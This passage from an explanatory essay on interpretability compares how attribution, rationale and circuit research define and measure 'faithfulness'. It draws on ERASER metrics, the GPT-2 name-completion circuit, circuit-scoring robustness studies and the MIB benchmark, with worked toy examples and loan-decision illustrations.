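Disclosure would let readers see whether two papers disagree about the model or only used different settings, but it wouldn't by itself make researchers agree. Even when Mahale fixed the way of scoring a circuit, which was the most influential choice, statements about GPT-2 small still differed 59% of the time.

### What remains once the choices are fixed

Once researchers fix the level of detail, the allowed mappings, and the inputs and interventions to test, there is a definite answer to whether an explanation is faithful to the network. They can calculate this answer for a tiny network and estimate it for a large one. Changing the inputs can change the answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task can describe the model poorly on another version, possibly because the model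 uses different methods for the two.

Even when these choices are fixed, more than one explanation can be faithful. Méloux and colleagues fixed all of them for the XOR network and still found thousands of explanations that counted as faithful. The phrase "true reasoning process" is misleading if it implies that only one description at each level is correct. It is safer to ask whether an explanation is true of the network under stated conditions, and which competing explanations are also true under those conditions.

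Researchers can be most confident about what the surviving explanations agree on. Two accounts of a bank's model might disagree about which neurons store an applicant's postcode, or the order in which the model combines it with income. If both correctly imply that a different postcode would have reversed the refusal, the applicant can rely on that without knowing which account is right about the rest.

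## Do attribution, rationale and circuit research mean the same thing by faithfulness?

Researchers must decide what to change in the model or its input, and what to measure, before they can say whether an explanation is faithful. Sun notes that these decisions vary with the type of explanation. Researchers who study feature attributions, rationales and circuits all report "faithfulness" scores, but these measure different things.

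### Three working definitions

Attribution researchers check whether the scores match what happens to the output when they alter the input. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, pick random groups of features, replace each group with neutral *baseline* values, and define faithfulness as the

correlation between (sum of the group's attribution scores) and (change in output).

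The correlation depends only on the proportions between scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A stricter measure, *infidelity*, is the average of (predicted change − actual change)², so lower is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another version of faithfulness, which requires only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. Some attribution methods always meet this requirement by design.

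For rationales, DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures in ERASER:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to its answer that a review is negative. That probability falls to 30% when the word "boring" is removed, and to 85% when the model sees only "boring". The comprehensiveness of "boring" is the first drop, 0.60, and its sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Confusingly, a good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because a low score means that the rationale alone preserves most of the model's confidence in its answer.

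Circuit researchers keep the circuit, switch off the rest of the network, and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (performance of the circuit) / (performance of the full model).

### One explanation under all three

A hypothetical model outputs 1 if either of its inputs, *a* or *b*, is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both inputs are 1, and someone explains the output by saying "because of *a*". To remove an input, the tester sets it to 0.

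| Test | What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1 with both inputs, 1 with only *a* | passes |
| Comprehensiveness | 1 with both inputs, 1 without *a* | fails |
| Attribution (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), removing one input at a time | predicted drops of 1 and 0, actual drops of 0 and 0 | wrong about *a* |
| Same attribution, removing both inputs | predicted drop of 1, actual drop of 1 | right |
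| Circuit with only *a*'s path, on this input | 1 from the circuit, 1 from the model | passes |
| Same circuit, on all four possible inputs | "*a*" against "*a* or *b*" | agrees on three of four |

The circuit is wrong when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. On the original input, testing the circuit is equivalent to testing sufficiency. Infidelity can miss both causes, like the test that deleted "superb" and "brilliant" one at a time. If the tester removes one input at a time, the best possible attribution gives both causes a score of 0.

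These tests disagree because the phrase "because of *a*" is ambiguous. It could mean that *a* was enough to produce the output, which is true, or that the output depended on *a*, which is false. Shanklin and colleagues argue that rationales and attribution scores are generally ambiguous in this way.

The difference matters to a loan applicant. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a low income or high debts, and an applicant has both. A letter that mentions only income gives a sufficient reason, but if the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, the bank will still refuse because of the debts. Shanklin and colleagues point out that these letters are partly meant to show people where their application fell short. Under the official interpretation of US lending law, lenders may not leave out a principal reason, so the letter should mention both income and debts.

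### Opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues also proved that these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They built a model with four features that outputs a score of 20 when all four are present, then compared three attributions. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they used each attribution's top two features as the rationale.

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
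|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores higher than the other on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points.

Some such reversals occur in ERASER's results, whereas a constructed model shows only that they are possible. Scoring each word by how sensitive the output is to it did better than attention weights on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention weights did better on sufficiency in five of them, though never by more than 0.015.

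Attribution researchers have split the term further. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a model with SHAP, a popular attribution method, and then intervened on the features. In one setting, the scores correlated modestly with the size of the interventions' effects (0.26) but essentially not at all with their direction (−0.05).

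### The circuit that completes "John gave a drink to"

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from the name-completion task, which researchers call *indirect object identification*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The model has 144 of them, and the circuit uses 26. Its main steps are:

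1. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") steer the next group away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers set the other heads to their average activations on similar sentences with three unrelated names. They measured performance, F, as the average gap between the model's internal scores for the right and the wrong name. Their faithfulness criterion was that

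|F(model) − F(circuit)|

should be small. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87% of the performance. They left the layers between the attention layers switched on throughout. Switching off all but the first of those layers makes the model unable to do the task, so the circuit depends on computation that the explanation doesn't describe.

Wang and colleagues used an example much like "*a* or *b*" to show why faithfulness is not enough. If a model has two copies of a circuit and needs only one, either copy alone looks faithful. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they switched off all the name mover heads, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called these *backup name mover heads* and added them to the circuit.

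Their second criterion, *completeness*, is that the circuit and the full model should suffer equally from losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

should be small. The circuit with only *a*'s path fails, because removing that path leaves the circuit with an output of 0 while the model still outputs 1. The GPT-2 circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found a gap of 3.09, which is most of the model's original performance.

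*Minimality* requires every head to matter in at least one condition. In a circuit with both paths, removing *b*'s path matters only once *a*'s path is gone, but that is enough for *b* to belong in the circuit. All 26 heads passed this test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original performance.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so anyone judging on faithfulness alone would have chosen it. But it was the worse explanation, because removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

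Some of the best evidence for the explanation came from testing a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

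### The score depends on how the rest is switched off

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores above 100% and below 0%. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. Switching off connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score. Using activations from another sentence, instead of an average over many, tended to lower it. The seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had all used different procedures.

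A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gap between the two names is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which hides the variation between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

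A circuit's score also depends on the choice of sentences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one GPT-2 circuit's score fell from 0.07 to −0.62 when the sentences mentioned three people instead of two.

Miller and colleagues then studied tiny networks built from known programs, where the correct circuit should be obvious. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential when the activation is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and penalized search methods for missing it, although those methods replaced activations instead of setting them to zero. When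 the correct circuit was redefined using the same procedure as the search, all three methods found it.

They conclude that the method used to switch off components helps define the task. If researchers set GPT-2's other components to zero, the circuit has to include the components that signal that a name should come next. If they instead replace the other components' activations with averages from similar sentences, those averages already carry that signal, and the circuit only has to determine which name. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods similarly depend on the baseline.

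Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, tried to make circuit scores comparable. They fixed the inputs that supply replacement activations and defined faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m measures performance and "empty" is the model with everything switched off. For the circuit with only *a*'s path, take m to be the number of inputs, out of four, on which the output is correct. If switching off means setting a path to 0, the empty model is right once and f = (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. If it means setting a path to 1, the circuit is still right three times. But so is the empty model, so f = 0. Dividing by the full model's performance alone would give 75% in both cases and hide the fact that in the second case *a*'s path does nothing.

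Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help a model do a task, and others wanted every part that affects it, including parts that make it worse. They therefore split the score in two and averaged each over many circuit sizes:

- *CPR* averages f, so higher is better.
- *CMD* averages |1 − f|, so 0 is best.

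A circuit with f = 1.2 outperforms the full model, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. This could happen when the circuit leaves out heads that make the correct name less likely. The same benchmark also includes interchange intervention accuracy among its faithfulness metrics.

Neither CPR nor CMD directly measures whether a method has found the right parts, so the researchers also trained a model with a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. A method that tests one connection at a time had the best CMD on GPT-2's name completion (0.02), but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 for random rankings. These were different models, and the researchers had run this slow method on fewer examples, so its GPT-2 circuit isn't necessarily wrong. But a good CMD on one model is weak evidence that the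 method can find the right parts of another.

### Outputs or process?

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the attribution measures depend only on the model's outputs for various inputs, so two models with identical outputs get identical scores. For example, one program for "*a* or *b*" might check *a* and stop if it is 1, while another always checks both. When both inputs are 1, the first program never looks at *b*, so "because of *a*" describes its process exactly. But the explanation fails on comprehensiveness for both programs.

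Shanklin and colleagues would not count this as a mistake, because they define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as accuracy about the reasoning process, so by their definition the test has rejected a faithful explanation.

Circuit researchers intervene inside the network, but they still score its output. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they measure faithfulness through fidelity. A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is off, but not that the intact network relies on the circuit in the same way. If a tester disables the first program's check of *a*, the program goes on to check *b* and still outputs 1. The completeness test would then require *b* in the circuit, even though the program had not used *b* on this input. Similarly, the backup heads normally do not move the right name to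 the output, so whether they belong in the explanation depends on whether it is meant to describe what the model did or what it would do if damaged.

DeYoung and colleagues made an assumption about process when they exempted two-part classifiers from faithfulness tests. But the words passed to the second part can hide the first part's real reason, as in the Iran example.

### How plausibility gets back in

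Although human expectations can still affect the result, none of these measures involves asking people whether an explanation is convincing. The circuit's 87% score depends on which heads stay on, so it would have been the same if Wang and colleagues had called the name movers "grammar heads".

The researchers did test some of the heads' labels separately. The name mover heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. In a test of copying, the name that a name mover head was attending to appeared among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other labels have less support. The researchers skipped some checks of the duplicate token heads for lack of time. The label *induction heads* comes from earlier research, where such heads helped continue repeated sequences, but in this circuit they seem to signal a word's position.

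Readers can easily forget these differences once the names are in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the name mover heads as responsible for the right answer, although GPT-2 small does almost as well without them.

Human annotations can affect the length of a rationale. To turn attribution scores into a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset. If people usually mark six words and the model relies on two, the faithfulness test removes four extra words. DeYoung and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this by averaging over five fixed lengths.

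People choose the baseline for an attribution. For example, US guidance gives lenders two example methods for finding the main reasons for refusing credit. They can compare the applicant with the average of people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average history | Points lost on income | Points lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
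| People who only just passed | $45,000 | 6 years | 5 | 20 | short credit history |
| All applicants | $70,000 | 5 years | 30 | 15 | low income |

Both reasons are accurate for their comparison. But a lender who chose the comparison after seeing the results could pick whichever reason sounded better.

### One property or several?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness always requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model, but that each measure specifies a different claim. This works well for attributions and rationales, the only types of explanation they cover. For example, "*a* was enough" and "the output depended on *a*" are both claims about behaviour that a tester can check.

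It works less well for circuits, because researchers usually present a circuit as an account of how the network works, and a score based on outputs can't establish that by itself. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that requiring a match with the internal computation would create a rival concept of faithfulness, not another way to specify the same one. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition seems to be one. Researchers therefore use one word for several properties, and an explanation can have one but lack another. A good sufficiency score doesn't establish comprehensiveness, and neither property can replace evidence about the process.

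Miller and colleagues want papers to describe exactly how they tested a circuit and what task they expected it to perform. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims. Lin and Liu list assumptions that circuit papers should state, including that an intervention doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. They criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating their assumptions, but Wang and colleagues did report that this assumption had failed when they described the backup heads.

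Researchers could often describe their result instead of calling it "faithful". For the GPT-2 circuit, they might write, "With all other attention heads set to their average on sentences with three unrelated names, these 26 heads keep 87% of the model's average preference for the right name." This tells readers what the researchers kept, how they switched off the rest, and what they measured. They should also report how much the result varies between sentences, the largest gap from the completeness test, and the separate evidence for calling a head a "name mover".
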